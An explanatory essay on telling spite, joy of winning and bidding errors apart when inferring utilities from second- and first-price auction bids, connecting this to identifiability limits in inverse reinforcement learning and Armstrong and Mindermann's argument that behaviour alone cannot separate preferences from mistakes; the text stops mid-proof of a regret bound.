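# Telling spite, joy of winning and bounded rationality apart when inferring utilities from behaviour

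## What does it mean to infer what someone wants from what they do?

Inferring a utility from behaviour means working backwards from a person's choices to a numerical description of what she wants. Economists do this when they use the bids in an auction to estimate what the object was worth to each bidder. Computer scientists do it with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine learns a person's goals by watching her. Both groups face the difficulty that a choice depends on what the chooser wants and on how well she pursues it, and an observer sees neither directly.

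In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the object at 50 but bids 67, which is 34% more. If she cared only about her own money, she could never gain by bidding above 50. She may be spiteful and want her rival to pay more if he wins. She may enjoy winning enough to pay for it. Or she may have made a mistake. Bids like hers are common in the laboratory. *Entry into Auctions* reports an experiment in which subjects in second-price auctions bid above their assigned value over half the time, and by 27% on average when they did.

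### Why a selfish bidder bids her value

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the two sealed-bid auctions relevant here. In both, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. William Vickrey argued for the second-price rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), and the format is often called the Vickrey auction. The analysis assumes private values, which means that each bidder knows what the object is worth to her and would not revise that value if she learned what others think of the object. In an experiment, the experimenter assigns the value.

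In a first-price auction, the best bid depends on how the others bid. A lower bid saves money if it wins but is less likely to win. Vickrey found that when two risk-neutral bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, each bids half her value in equilibrium, so a bidder with a value of 50 bids 25. If she dislikes risk or expects tougher rivals, she should bid a different amount.

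Under the second-price rule her bid settles whether she wins and has no effect on what she pays when she does. Compare a bid of 50 with a bid of 67, against different levels of the highest rival bid:

- **The rival bids 40.** Both bids win, both pay 40, and both leave her with 10. A bid under 40 would have thrown that 10 away.
- **The rival bids 60.** A bid of 50 loses and earns nothing. A bid of 67 wins, and she pays 60 for something worth 50.
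- **The rival bids 80.** Both bids lose and earn nothing. She could win only by bidding over 80, at a loss of 30.

If the rival bids exactly 50, she earns nothing whether she wins or loses. So bidding 67 never does better than bidding 50 and sometimes does worse. Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) prove the general result similarly. Bidding her value earns as much as any winning bid could if her value is above the highest rival bid, and as much as any losing bid could if it is below. Game theorists call bidding her value a dominant strategy.

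The argument requires no assumptions about the rivals' values, their cleverness or her own taste for risk, which makes the second-price auction a useful test case. *An Externality-Robust Auction* points out that most behavioural models that produce overbidding in first-price auctions do not produce it in second-price ones, because bidding one's value is dominant there. Risk aversion therefore can't explain overbidding in a second-price auction. Nor can a wrong guess about the rival, since no belief about his bid makes 67 a better bid than 50 for someone who works out the consequences correctly and wants only money.

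### One formula for the motives, and a rule for mistakes

Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, modelled bidders who dislike a rival's surplus, and set against this a model of bidders who love to win. One line can hold both:

**utility = own surplus + w (if she wins) − α × the rival's surplus**

Own surplus is her value minus the price if she wins and zero if she loses, and the rival's surplus is defined the same way. Winning is worth w to her, apart from the value of the object. The weight α measures her spite, so her utility falls by α for each unit of surplus the rival gains. Setting w and α to zero gives back the selfish bidder, and a negative α describes an altruist.

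Suppose there is one rival, who bids his own value. Each cell gives her utility from bidding 50 and then from bidding 67.

| Rival's value and bid | Selfish | Spiteful (α = 1) | Eager to win (w = 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 27, 27 |
| 60 | 0, −10 | −10, −10 | 0, 7 |
| 80 | 0, 0 | −30, −13 | 0, 0 |

The eager bidder gains from the higher bid in the middle row, where she wins an auction she would otherwise have lost. The object and the victory are together worth 67 to her, so the dominance argument holds with 67 in place of 50. The spiteful bidder gains in the bottom row, where she loses either way but her losing bid sets the price the rival pays.

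A spiteful bidder has no dominant strategy, because her best bid depends on what her rival will do. When two bidders both have α = 1 and values spread evenly between 0 and 100, a bidder with a value of 50 bids about 67 in the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues derive. If she knows her rival will bid his value, her best bid is 75. To infer α from her bid, an observer therefore needs a view about how she expected her rival to bid.

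The standard way to model the bidder's mistakes is the logit rule, which makes the probability of each bid proportional to exp(λ × expected utility of that bid). When λ, her precision, is 0, she picks at random, and as λ grows she settles on the best bid almost every time. IRL researchers call the same rule Boltzmann rationality.

If she is selfish and the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a bid of 67 is a small mistake. Overbidding hurts her only when his bid lands between 50 and 67, which happens 17% of the time and then costs her 8.5 on average, so the expected cost is about 1.4. A bid of 67 is therefore about a quarter as likely as a bid of 50 when λ = 1, and 87% as likely when λ = 0.1. Moderate overbids are frequent errors in this auction because they cost little.

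But a bid of 33 also costs her 1.4 on average, so the logit rule makes it exactly as likely as 67, and noise spreads her bids evenly on both sides of 50. Repeated experiments, however, have found more overbidding than underbidding. To explain this, Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, propose a systematic error that pushes choices in one direction. Their bidders understand that a higher bid brings possible gains and possible losses, but may overestimate how much it improves the chance of winning, or underestimate what it could cost. No value of λ captures this error, because it is in the expected utility that the bidder calculates before any noise is added.

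### What the spite weight leaves out

Several neighbouring motives also lead people to harm a rival, and the formula fits some of them badly.

*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) considers the mildest form of spite, in which a bidder puts her own payoff first and harms others only when doing so doesn't reduce it. If she knew that she was about to lose to a bid of 80, she would bid just under 80 to push up the price. She would not bid 67 if the rival's bid might fall between 50 and 67, because she could then lose money. A positive α implies a stronger form of spite, in which she will give up some of her own payoff to hurt him. Morgan and colleagues note that in 1971 the biologist W. D. Hamilton called an action that harms both the actor and others "strongly spiteful".

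Inequality aversion is a dislike of gaps between people's payoffs. A losing bidder who dislikes inequality resents the winner's profit, much as a spiteful one does. The two losers react differently if the winner has paid more than the object is worth to him. The spiteful loser is even better off, because the winner's negative surplus, weighted by α, counts as a gain for her. The inequality-averse loser dislikes being ahead and would prefer the winner to recover some of his loss.

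Retaliation depends on what the other person has done. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* models bidders who know one another's values. Those with lower values overbid out of spite, and those with higher values retaliate by underbidding. This can hurt an overbidder, who may win the object at a price above its worth to him. An agent with a constant α has no reason to respond to provocation. Definitions of spite vary, and in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define it as an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences under at least some conditions, which includes vengefulness. They distinguish it from punishing for instrumental reasons.

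That last distinction is important in commercial auctions, where a firm may want its competitor to overpay because a weaker competitor means higher profits next year. *Asymmetric-valued Spectrum Auction and Competition in Wireless Broadband Services* (2013) calls mobile operators "spiteful" when they take their rival's profits into account in their bids, and gives each operator a weight α much like the one above. But such an operator wants market position. If the two firms were never going to compete again, it would have no reason to harm its rival, whereas a truly spiteful bidder still would. Morgan and colleagues say their results hold whether the motive is envy or shrewd calculation. Leaving the motive open is reasonable when predicting bids, but inferring what a bidder values requires telling the two motives apart.

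### Rewards, planners and what data can fix

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and plays the role that utility plays in economics. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for the rule, rational or otherwise, that turns a reward function into a policy. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the observed policy, the pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour when p(R) = π.

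For the bidder, the situation is the value she holds and the action is her bid. Her policy lists what she bids, or how likely each bid is, at every value from 0 to 100. Spite and joy of winning are part of the reward R, while noise, limited reasoning and false beliefs are part of the planner p. The observer sees only the policy, which R and p produce together. IRL methods usually deal with this by fixing the planner in advance, assuming that the person chooses optimally or follows the logit rule.

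Even with the planner fixed, different wants can produce the same behaviour. Consider two people, both free of spite and error, bidding for a painting whose worth to them nobody else knows:

- Anna values the painting at 50 and winning at 17. She bids 67.
- Beth values the painting at 60 and winning at 7. She bids 67.

These two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data, so no number of second-price bids for the painting would let us distinguish Anna from Beth. The sum v + w, where v is the value of the object, is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it uniquely, but v and w are not identifiable separately.

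The phrase "of this kind" is essential to the definition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes it precise by treating the source of data as a function f of the true reward R*. The learner observes f(R*), and even with infinite data it cannot distinguish R* from any other reward function that f maps to the same result. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also includes the environment in f, which makes it possible to study how much the ambiguity depends on the environment.

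Some ambiguity comes only from having too few observations. If someone bids 67 for an item worth 50 to them, that single bid might be a slip, but a thousand of their bids at the same value will show whether the bids scatter around 50 or around 67.

To solve the puzzle of Anna and Beth, we need a different kind of observation, such as the most each would pay for the painting in a shop with posted prices, where there is nobody to beat. Anna will pay up to 50 and Beth up to 60, and we can then work out from their earlier bids what winning is worth to each. The same problem arises in IRL. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that infinitely many reward functions yield the policy seen in any one task, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows how a second setting can help. For agents whose actions have a linear effect on their situation and whose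 rewards are quadratic, it gives the conditions under which two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The two agents must share the reward but differ in how their actions affect their situation or in how heavily they discount the future.

The leftover constant is harmless, because adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number never changes what is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to identical behaviour in every environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in units. With logit choice the units do affect behaviour, but their effect can't be separated from that of λ, because doubling every utility and halving λ gives the same probabilities. The formula for the bidder fixes the units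 by counting one unit of her own money as one unit of utility, so w is an amount of money and α is a rate of exchange between her money and the rival's.

A more serious ambiguity arises when the planner is also unknown. Suppose the experimenter has assigned the value of 50, and the woman bids 17 over her value every time. She may love winning and choose perfectly, or she may want only money and make the same mistake at every value. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that watching a person in more environments need not resolve this kind of doubt. To get further, the observer needs a normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

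## When do spite, joy of winning and error lead to the same choices?

A single overbid fits all three explanations, so an observer can tell them apart only by looking at how the bid changes with the bidder's value. This requires a formula for each explanation. The formulas are simplest if values run from 0 to 1, so the bidder who valued the object at 50 and bid 67 now has a value of 0.5 and bids 0.667. She has one rival. Each bidder knows their own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

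### The spiteful bid, step by step

Morgan and colleagues look for an equilibrium bid function b(v), which is each bidder's best choice when the other uses it too. Both bidders have the same spite weight α, and a bidder with a higher value bids more.

Suppose the bidder raises her bid by a small amount ε. If her rival's value is above hers, he still wins but pays ε more. This happens with probability 1 − v, and each unit he loses is worth α to her, so she gains α(1 − v)ε.

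The higher bid also beats a rival who had bid just above her, and in equilibrium such a rival's value is about v too. She now pays b(v) for an object worth v and loses b(v) − v. She also misses the satisfaction of watching him lose the same amount, which was worth α(b(v) − v) to her. Rivals who bid within ε of her have values within ε/b′(v) of hers, where b′(v) is the slope of the bid function. Her expected loss is therefore (1 + α)(b(v) − v)ε/b′(v).

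At the best bid, the gain and the cost are equal:

(1 + α)(b(v) − v) = α(1 − v)b′(v)

Most solutions of this equation grow without limit as v approaches 1, and Morgan and colleagues rule them out by requiring b(1) to be finite. One straight line remains:

**b(v) = ((1 + α)v + α) / (1 + 2α)**

The overbid, b(v) − v, is α(1 − v)/(1 + 2α). It is largest for a bidder with a value of 0 and falls to zero for a bidder with a value of 1. Spite raises bids mainly because a losing bid sets the price the rival pays. A bidder with the highest possible value almost never loses, so she has almost no chance of setting that price.

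Adding rivals would not change her bid. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, found the same result in a closely related model and called it surprising. A small change in her bid matters only when all but one of her rivals have bid less than she has. The probability of that multiplies both the gain and the cost, so it cancels out.

### Joy of winning and error can match it

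A bidder who values the item at v and gets extra utility w from winning bids v + w, so she overbids by the same amount at every value. Morgan and colleagues conclude that an observer can easily distinguish this motive from spite, which makes bidders overbid by less as their value rises.

With α = 1, the spiteful bid is (2v + 1)/3. At a value of 0.5, this equals 0.667, which is also the bid of someone with w = 1/6. The first two columns of bids below show how the two bidders' bids differ at other values.

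| Value | Spite, α = 1 | Joy, w = 1/6 | Joy, w = (1 − v)/3 | Selfish, averages her value with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.967 | 0.867 | 0.867 |

So an experimenter who assigns the values can measure both motives at once, if they assume that w is constant and that nobody makes mistakes. Repeating the derivation for bidders who have both motives gives the spiteful bid plus w/(1 + α). This extension is not in Morgan and colleagues' paper. The experimenter can then calculate α from the slope of the bid function and use α and the function's height to calculate w. For example, if people bid 0.50 at a value of 0.2 and 0.95 at a value of 0.8, the slope is 0.75, so α is 0.5. Spite alone would produce bids of 0.40 and 0.85. The remaining 0.10 is w/(1 + α), so w is 0.15.

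The last two columns of the table show what happens without those assumptions. Both matches follow from setting other bid functions equal to those of Morgan and colleagues, who do not derive either match themselves.

Joy of winning can produce the same bids as spite if it shrinks as the bidder's value rises, with w = (1 − v)/3. This preference is plausible, because a bidder with a low value expects to lose and may enjoy an unexpected win more than an expected one. She bids v + (1 − v)/3 = (2v + 1)/3, exactly as the spiteful bidder does. If w can vary freely with v, joy of winning fits any pattern of overbidding, since w can be set equal to the observed overbid. The claim that the two motives are easy to distinguish therefore depends on assuming that w is constant, and the bids neither support nor refute that assumption.

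Now suppose a selfish bidder overestimates what the object is worth to her because she anchors on the highest possible value. She puts a weight of 2/3 on her true value, v, and 1/3 on the top of the range, which is 1. She then follows the textbook advice and bids her estimate, (2/3)v + 1/3. A spiteful bidder with α = 1 would make the same bid at every value between 0 and 1, so an observer who saw only their values and bids could not tell the two bidders apart.

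If she puts any weight k below 1/2 on the top of the range, she bids like a spiteful bidder with α = k/(1 − 2k), so a weight of 1/4 looks like α = 0.5. The match doesn't extend to larger weights because no amount of spite raises the equilibrium bid more than halfway from v to 1. A bidder who bid above that point would have to be making a mistake, enjoying the win, or expecting her rival to behave differently.

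This averaging mistake is a convenient invention, and Morgan and colleagues' paper contains no evidence that anyone makes it. But it is no stranger than many errors that psychologists have documented, and it shows that bids could fit the spiteful bid function perfectly at every value without establishing spite.

The coincidence depends on values being spread evenly. Suppose the experimenter makes low values more common, so that a rival's value exceeds v with probability (1 − v)² instead of 1 − v. Morgan and colleagues' general formula then gives a spiteful overbid of (1 − v)/5 when α = 1, because a losing bidder is less likely to face someone whose price she can raise. At a value of 0.5, the spiteful bid falls from 0.667 to 0.6. The bidder with the shrinking joy of winning still bids 0.667, and so does the averaging bidder if she keeps the same weights. A second distribution of values would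 therefore separate spite from these two explanations, although a more flexible model of error could fit those bids too.

### When nobody sees the values

Outside the laboratory the observer usually sees bids and has to infer the values, and the ambiguity becomes much worse. Suppose she has records of a great many two-bidder second-price auctions, and the bids are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with no relation between one bidder's bid and the other's. Each of these stories fits the records exactly:

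| Explanation | Values spread evenly over | Winner's average value | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite, α = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| Joy of winning, w = 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | 0.444 | −0.111 |
| Selfish and free of error | 1/3 to 1 | 0.778 | 0.222 |

The average price is 0.556 in every row. (The example and its arithmetic are not from the literature, but they use only the two bid functions.) Depending on the explanation, the typical winner has made a moderate profit, paid more than the object was worth for the pleasure of winning, or got a bargain. Observing more auctions would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same distribution of bids. Comparing bidders with different values separated a constant w from spite earlier, but it would not help here because the observer no longer knows who has which value.

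There are many more than three such stories. The spiteful overbid depends on how far a bidder's value is from the top of the range, not on the bottom of the range. So for every α between 0 and 1, values spread evenly from (1 − α)/(3(1 + α)) to 1 produce the same bids. With α = 0.5, the values run from 1/9 to 1. An α above 1 or a constant w above 1/3 would require some bidders to have negative values, so the observer can exclude both if she is sure that nobody dislikes the object. Under that assumption, the bids limit how strong each motive can be, but they do not show whether it is present.

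Economists who estimate values from auction records have to choose one of these explanations, and they usually assume that bidders care only about their own money. Morgan and colleagues warn that if bidders are spiteful, the estimated values will be too high, and so will anything calculated from them, such as the reserve price (the lowest price the seller should accept).

### Spite and risk aversion in the first-price auction

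In a first-price auction, risk aversion can also explain high bids. A risk-averse bidder shades her bid less than a risk-neutral one because she accepts a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. Economists often model her with the utility function u(t) = t^ρ, where t is her profit. She is risk-neutral when ρ = 1 and becomes more risk-averse as ρ falls below 1.

The bid functions come from the same kind of balancing as before. If a spiteful bidder raises her bid slightly, she pays more whenever she wins, which happens with probability v. In return she sometimes overtakes a rival whose value is about equal to hers. That earns her v − b(v), and it also denies him a profit of v − b(v), which is worth α times as much. The equilibrium condition is

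(1 + α)(v − b(v)) = v b′(v)

and its solution is b(v) = v(1 + α)/(2 + α). A risk-averse bidder has no interest in her rival's profit, but an extra unit of money matters less to her when she already stands to gain, so she minds the higher price less. Her condition is

(1/ρ)(v − b(v)) = v b′(v)

The two conditions are identical when ρ = 1/(1 + α). For example, a spiteful bidder with α = 1 and a risk-averse bidder with ρ = 1/2 both bid two-thirds of their value, whereas a selfish, risk-neutral bidder would bid half. Morgan and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. So first-price bids cannot distinguish the two models, even when the experimenter has assigned the values.

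In an experiment that Morgan and colleagues discuss, Holt and Sherman estimated ρ at 0.47 in two-bidder first-price auctions and described their subjects' utility as roughly a square root. By the same conversion, this estimate can equally be read as a spite weight of about 1.1.

Error can also produce these bids. Suppose a selfish, risk-neutral bidder overestimates her value by a third, so that she thinks an object worth 0.6 is worth 0.8. If she judges her rival's bids correctly, she bids half of her estimate, which is two-thirds of the object's true value to her. An analyst who assumed she was selfish and accurate would wrongly infer that her value was 0.8. He would infer the same if she were accurate and had α = 1.

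A constant joy of winning, w, does not fit, because it adds w to every bid and leaves the slope at one half. A bidder who places no value on the object would then still bid w for it. Morgan and colleagues call this prediction odd and knew of no study that had confirmed it.

Spite and risk aversion are no longer equivalent once the same people also bid in a second-price auction, where a risk-averse bidder bids her value and a spiteful one bids more. With α = 1 or ρ = 1/2, a seller facing two bidders expects 0.444 from a first-price auction under both explanations. From a second-price auction, he expects 0.556 if they are spiteful and 0.333 if they are risk-averse. The second-price auction also distinguishes the overestimating bidder from the spiteful one, because she would bid 4v/3, which equals the spiteful bid only at a value of 0.5.

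### Games with a fixed total

Spite can affect bids in both auctions because the seller takes some of the money, so a bidder can make her rival poorer without making herself richer. She can't do this in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so spite and ordinary self-interest lead to the same choices there.

To see this, let the total be c and let her own payoff be x, so that her rival gets c − x. Her utility is

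x − α(c − x) = (1 + α)x − αc

The last term is the same whatever she does, so spite only multiplies her own payoff by 1 + α. A player who always chooses the best option therefore behaves as if α were zero.

If she chooses by the logit rule, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(λ(1 + α)x), where x is now her expected payoff from that option. Only the product λ(1 + α) can be estimated from her choices, and more data will not separate the two factors. A selfish player with λ = 2, a spiteful one with λ = 1 and α = 1, and a very spiteful and rather careless one with λ = 0.5 and α = 3 would choose each option with the same probability in every constant-sum game. This result follows from the logit rule and Morgan and colleagues' definition of spite, but does not come from their work.

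Joy of winning can enter the same product. Suppose two people play a game in which the winner gets 10 and the loser nothing, and one of them has to choose between a move that wins 60% of the time and a move that wins 50% of the time. A selfish player with λ = 1 picks the better move with a probability of 73%. Any of the following changes raises this to 88%:

- She is just as selfish but more careful, with λ = 2.
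- She is spiteful, with α = 1, so that a defeat hurts as much as a victory pleases.
- She enjoys winning, with w = 10.

From her choices in this game, an observer can infer only λ((1 + α)c + w), where c is the prize. If she plays better than self-interest at λ = 1 would predict, the observer can't tell whether she is more skilled, more spiteful or more eager to win. Observing games with different prizes would separate λ(1 + α), the coefficient of c, from λw. That would give the ratio w/(1 + α), but it still would not show how spiteful she is.

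This result is somewhat awkward, because one might expect spite to be most visible in a contest over a fixed prize. The second-price auction is more informative because a losing bid can raise the price the rival pays without costing the loser anything.

### How much depends on the definition of spite

Some definitions of spite differ only in scale. Brandt and colleagues' bidders maximise a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) writes such a utility as (1 − a) × own payoff − a × rivals' payoffs (with a here replacing the paper's α). Chen and Kempe (2012), in *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, note that Morgan and colleagues' definition differs from Brandt and colleagues' only in leaving out the factor on the bidder's own surplus. Dividing Brandt and colleagues' utility by 1 − a gives Morgan and colleagues' version,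 whose spite weight α equals a/(1 − a). *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) reverses the weights, so a number near zero describes the most spiteful bidder.

A reader who comes across a "spite parameter of 0.25" therefore needs to know whose it is:

| Definition | Utility with a parameter of 0.25 | Equivalent α | Bid at a value of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues | own − 0.25 × rival's | 0.25 | 0.583 |
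| Brandt and colleagues | 0.75 × own − 0.25 × rival's | 0.33 | 0.600 |
| *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* | 0.25 × own − 0.75 × rival's | 3 | 0.714 |

With error-free bidders, the choice of units changes no prediction, but it does change how one describes the result about constant-sum games. With Brandt and colleagues' weights, utility in such a game is (1 − a)x − a(c − x), which simplifies to x − ac. The spite weight a now appears only in a constant, which doesn't affect choices, so the data identify the precision λ but not a. With Morgan and colleagues' weights, the data identify only the product λ(1 + α). Both descriptions leave the same things unknown, but a researcher who used the first convention might report that she had measured a player's precision, while one who used the second would know that she had not. Comparing λ between a spiteful person and a selfish one makes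 sense only after deciding what a unit of utility is.

Definitions of spite also differ in whom it is aimed at. Chen and Kempe let each bidder resent only some of her rivals. When every bidder resents d of her n − 1 rivals with the same strength α, their second-price formula depends on α and d only through αd/(n − 1), which is a bidder's average spite per rival. So a bidder with α = 1 who resents one of her four rivals and doesn't care about the others bids the same as a bidder with α = 0.25 who resents all four.

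*Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) studies bidders who differ in how spiteful they are. With two bidders and evenly spread values, each still bids along one of Morgan and colleagues' lines, but the α that fits the line is no longer the bidder's true α. Sharma and Sandholm call it her "expressed" spite. In equilibrium, the more spiteful bidder exaggerates her spite and the less spiteful one understates hers. For example, a bidder with a true α of 0.5 has an expressed α of 1 against a selfish rival and 0.1 against a rival whose true α is 0.9. An observer who knows the values and sees both bidders' bid functions can solve for both true αs, provided each bidder correctly anticipated the other's bidding.

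Changing what the spiteful person wants to damage can even reverse the effect. Morgan and colleagues argue that their overbidding result is robust because it holds for quite general utility functions that fall when the rival's surplus rises. But a bidder might care about the price her rival pays and ignore what he gets for it. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* reports that Maasland and Onderstal (2007) studied this case and found the effect on second-price auctions ambiguous.

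A small calculation, which is not one of their results, shows why. Suppose the loser gains one unit for each unit the winner pays, with two bidders and evenly spread values as before. The equilibrium bid is then v/3 + 1/6. A bidder with a value of 0.1 bids 0.2, more than a selfish bidder would, but a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids only 0.333, less than a selfish bidder would. She bids less because she benefits from the price her rival pays if she loses. A test that looked for spite only among overbidders would therefore miss her.

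*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* itself uses the mild definition, under which a bidder never gives up her own payoff to harm a rival. In the sealed-bid auction with evenly spread values, she bids v. Her bids then no longer match those produced by joy of winning or averaging, but they do match those of a bidder with no spite. Telling her in advance that her rival will outbid her, and by how much, would reveal her spite but not its strength, since she would push up his price in the same way whether α were 0.01 or 1.

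To distinguish her from these bidders, one needs a sale in which harming a rival costs the bidder money. Suppose a seller offers the object to her at 0.5 and, if she declines, offers it to her rival at 0.5. If her value is 0.45, she declines if she is selfish or mildly spiteful, but accepts if she has α = 1. She loses 0.05 by buying, but declining would have given her rival an expected profit of 0.125. The paper proves that, among single-object sales in which honest bidding is an equilibrium and never loses money, only fixed sequences of offers like this are immune to the mild form of spite.

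## Can behaviour alone tell a preference from a mistake?

Changing how values are distributed can separate spite from error where the two previously predicted exactly the same behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no number of such experiments would leave only one explanation, because any motive could produce any behaviour given some way of making mistakes.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

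In their notation, a planner p turns a person's reward R into her policy π. They assume that the observer, unlike any real one, knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her any longer would teach him nothing. They also allow a planner to be any function from rewards to policies.

For every policy π and every reward R, some planner p outputs π when given R. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given, so the pair (p, R) fits everything the observer has seen for any R. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial.

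Consider again a bidder who bids (2v + 1)/3 at every value v, against a rival who does the same. Each row of this table describes someone who would make exactly her bids:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her own surplus minus her rival's (α = 1) | Picks the best bid |
| Her own surplus | Overestimates her value, then picks the best bid |
| Her rival's surplus minus her own | Picks the worst bid |
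| Nothing | Bids (2v + 1)/3 by rote |
| To bid (2v + 1)/3 | Picks the best bid |
| Not to bid (2v + 1)/3 | Picks the worst bid |

The bidder in the third row wants her rival to profit at her expense, but always chooses the bid that serves this aim worst. Minimising the negative of a quantity is the same as maximising the quantity, so she bids like the spiteful bidder in the first row. In general, if any pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as p would treat its negative. For example, the mistaken selfish bidder could equally be someone who wants to lose money and plans according to −p.

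Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the last three rows degenerate, because they are built out of the policy itself:

- An indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, goes with a reward of zero for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, goes with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- The negated version of the greedy pair has a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the lowest reward.

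Her bids rule out some combinations of reward and planner. She can't be both selfish and free of error, and a planner that bids 0.5 at every value could not have produced her bids. But they don't rule out any reward on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that claims about what ought to be can't be derived from claims about what is.

### Why more auctions do not settle it

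An observer could tell Anna from Beth in a shop with posted prices because neither made errors, so each new setting added another equation in the same unknowns. If the planner is known, even one setting narrows the set of possible rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if the person follows a form of the logit rule, her behaviour determines the reward up to a term that depends only on her situation.

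With an unknown planner, each new setting also adds an unknown, namely the mistake the bidder makes in that setting. Suppose low values become more common, and the bidder with a value of 0.5 lowers her bid from 0.667 to 0.6, as spite with α = 1 predicts. This rules out a selfish bidder who averages her value with the top of the range and still gives the top a weight of 1/3, but not one who now gives it a weight of 1/5. The bidder who uses 1/5 would match the spiteful bidder at every other value too, and someone could plausibly think less about the top of the range when high values are rare.

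Some mistakes need no such adjustment. A selfish bidder might misread the instructions and believe that the experimenter will pay her a sum equal to her own profit minus her rival's. As long as she believes this, she will bid like a spiteful bidder with α = 1 in every possible auction. Armstrong and Mindermann don't use this example, but their proof covers all such cases at once, because the observer can count the auction as part of the bidder's situation. Her policy then describes what she does in all auctions, and a planner that outputs this larger policy for every reward still exists.

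*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a lower limit on the worst-case error rate when two possible worlds produce the same record of behaviour but call for different actions. If the bidder's record would be the same whether or not she is spiteful, an observer who reads it will say "spite" with the same probability q in either case. He is right with probability q if she is spiteful and 1 − q if she isn't, so in one of the two cases he is wrong at least half the time. A longer record of the same kind doesn't change this.

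False beliefs alone are enough to create this ambiguity, even when people plan well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who choose well given their reward, their discount factor (how much they care about the future) and their beliefs about what each action leads to. Without further restrictions, their choices do not determine these three things.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice holds cards that beat anything except one unlikely hand, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that his hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet calling is reasonable under either explanation. Her choice in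 a hand where she knew Bob's cards would seem to reveal which she wanted, but that inference assumes that she wants the same thing in both hands and acts sensibly on cards she can see.

One could instead look at how Alice reached her decision. If she were a computer program that calculated her chance of winning from the cards and called whenever it was above one half, she would appear to want money. This method uses more than behaviour, and it works only if we know what the parts of the program stand for, which is much harder with a brain. In a forum post with a shorter version of the argument, Armstrong describes a machine whose preferences remain unclear even when we know its full program. It presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes, or the second, in which case the switch lets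 it do so. Or the switch may change what it wants.

If we ask the bidder why she bid so much, her answer is also behaviour. It is evidence about her motives only if we assume that she knows them and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

### What a wrong guess can cost

All six explanations in the table predict the same bids, so an observer who only wants to forecast the bidder's next bid can use any of them. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, similarly objected that existing methods still perform well enough, even though they aren't guaranteed to find the true reward. This is a fair defence of methods that imitate people, but it doesn't cover someone who has to act for the bidder. When her value is 0.5, the right bid to make for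 her is 0.667 if she is spiteful, 0.5 if she is selfish and mistaken, and nothing if she wants her rival to profit at her expense.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad a wrong guess is by regret, which is the value of the best policy under the true reward minus the value of the policy actually followed. Suppose a seller offers an object at 40 to a bidder who values it at 50, and an assistant must decide for her whether to buy. If she wants money, buying is worth 10 to her and declining is worth 0. If she has the negated reward, buying is worth −10 and declining is still worth 0. Buying therefore has a regret of 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, while declining has a regret of 10 in the first and 0 in the second. If the assistant tosses a coin, his expected regret is 5 in either case. No other strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret, because the expected regrets in the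 two cases always add up to 10.

The general proof uses the same sum. Let M be the most that any policy can earn under some reward R, let m be the least, and let G be what the assistant's policy earns. His regret is M − G under R and G − m under −R. The two add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound:

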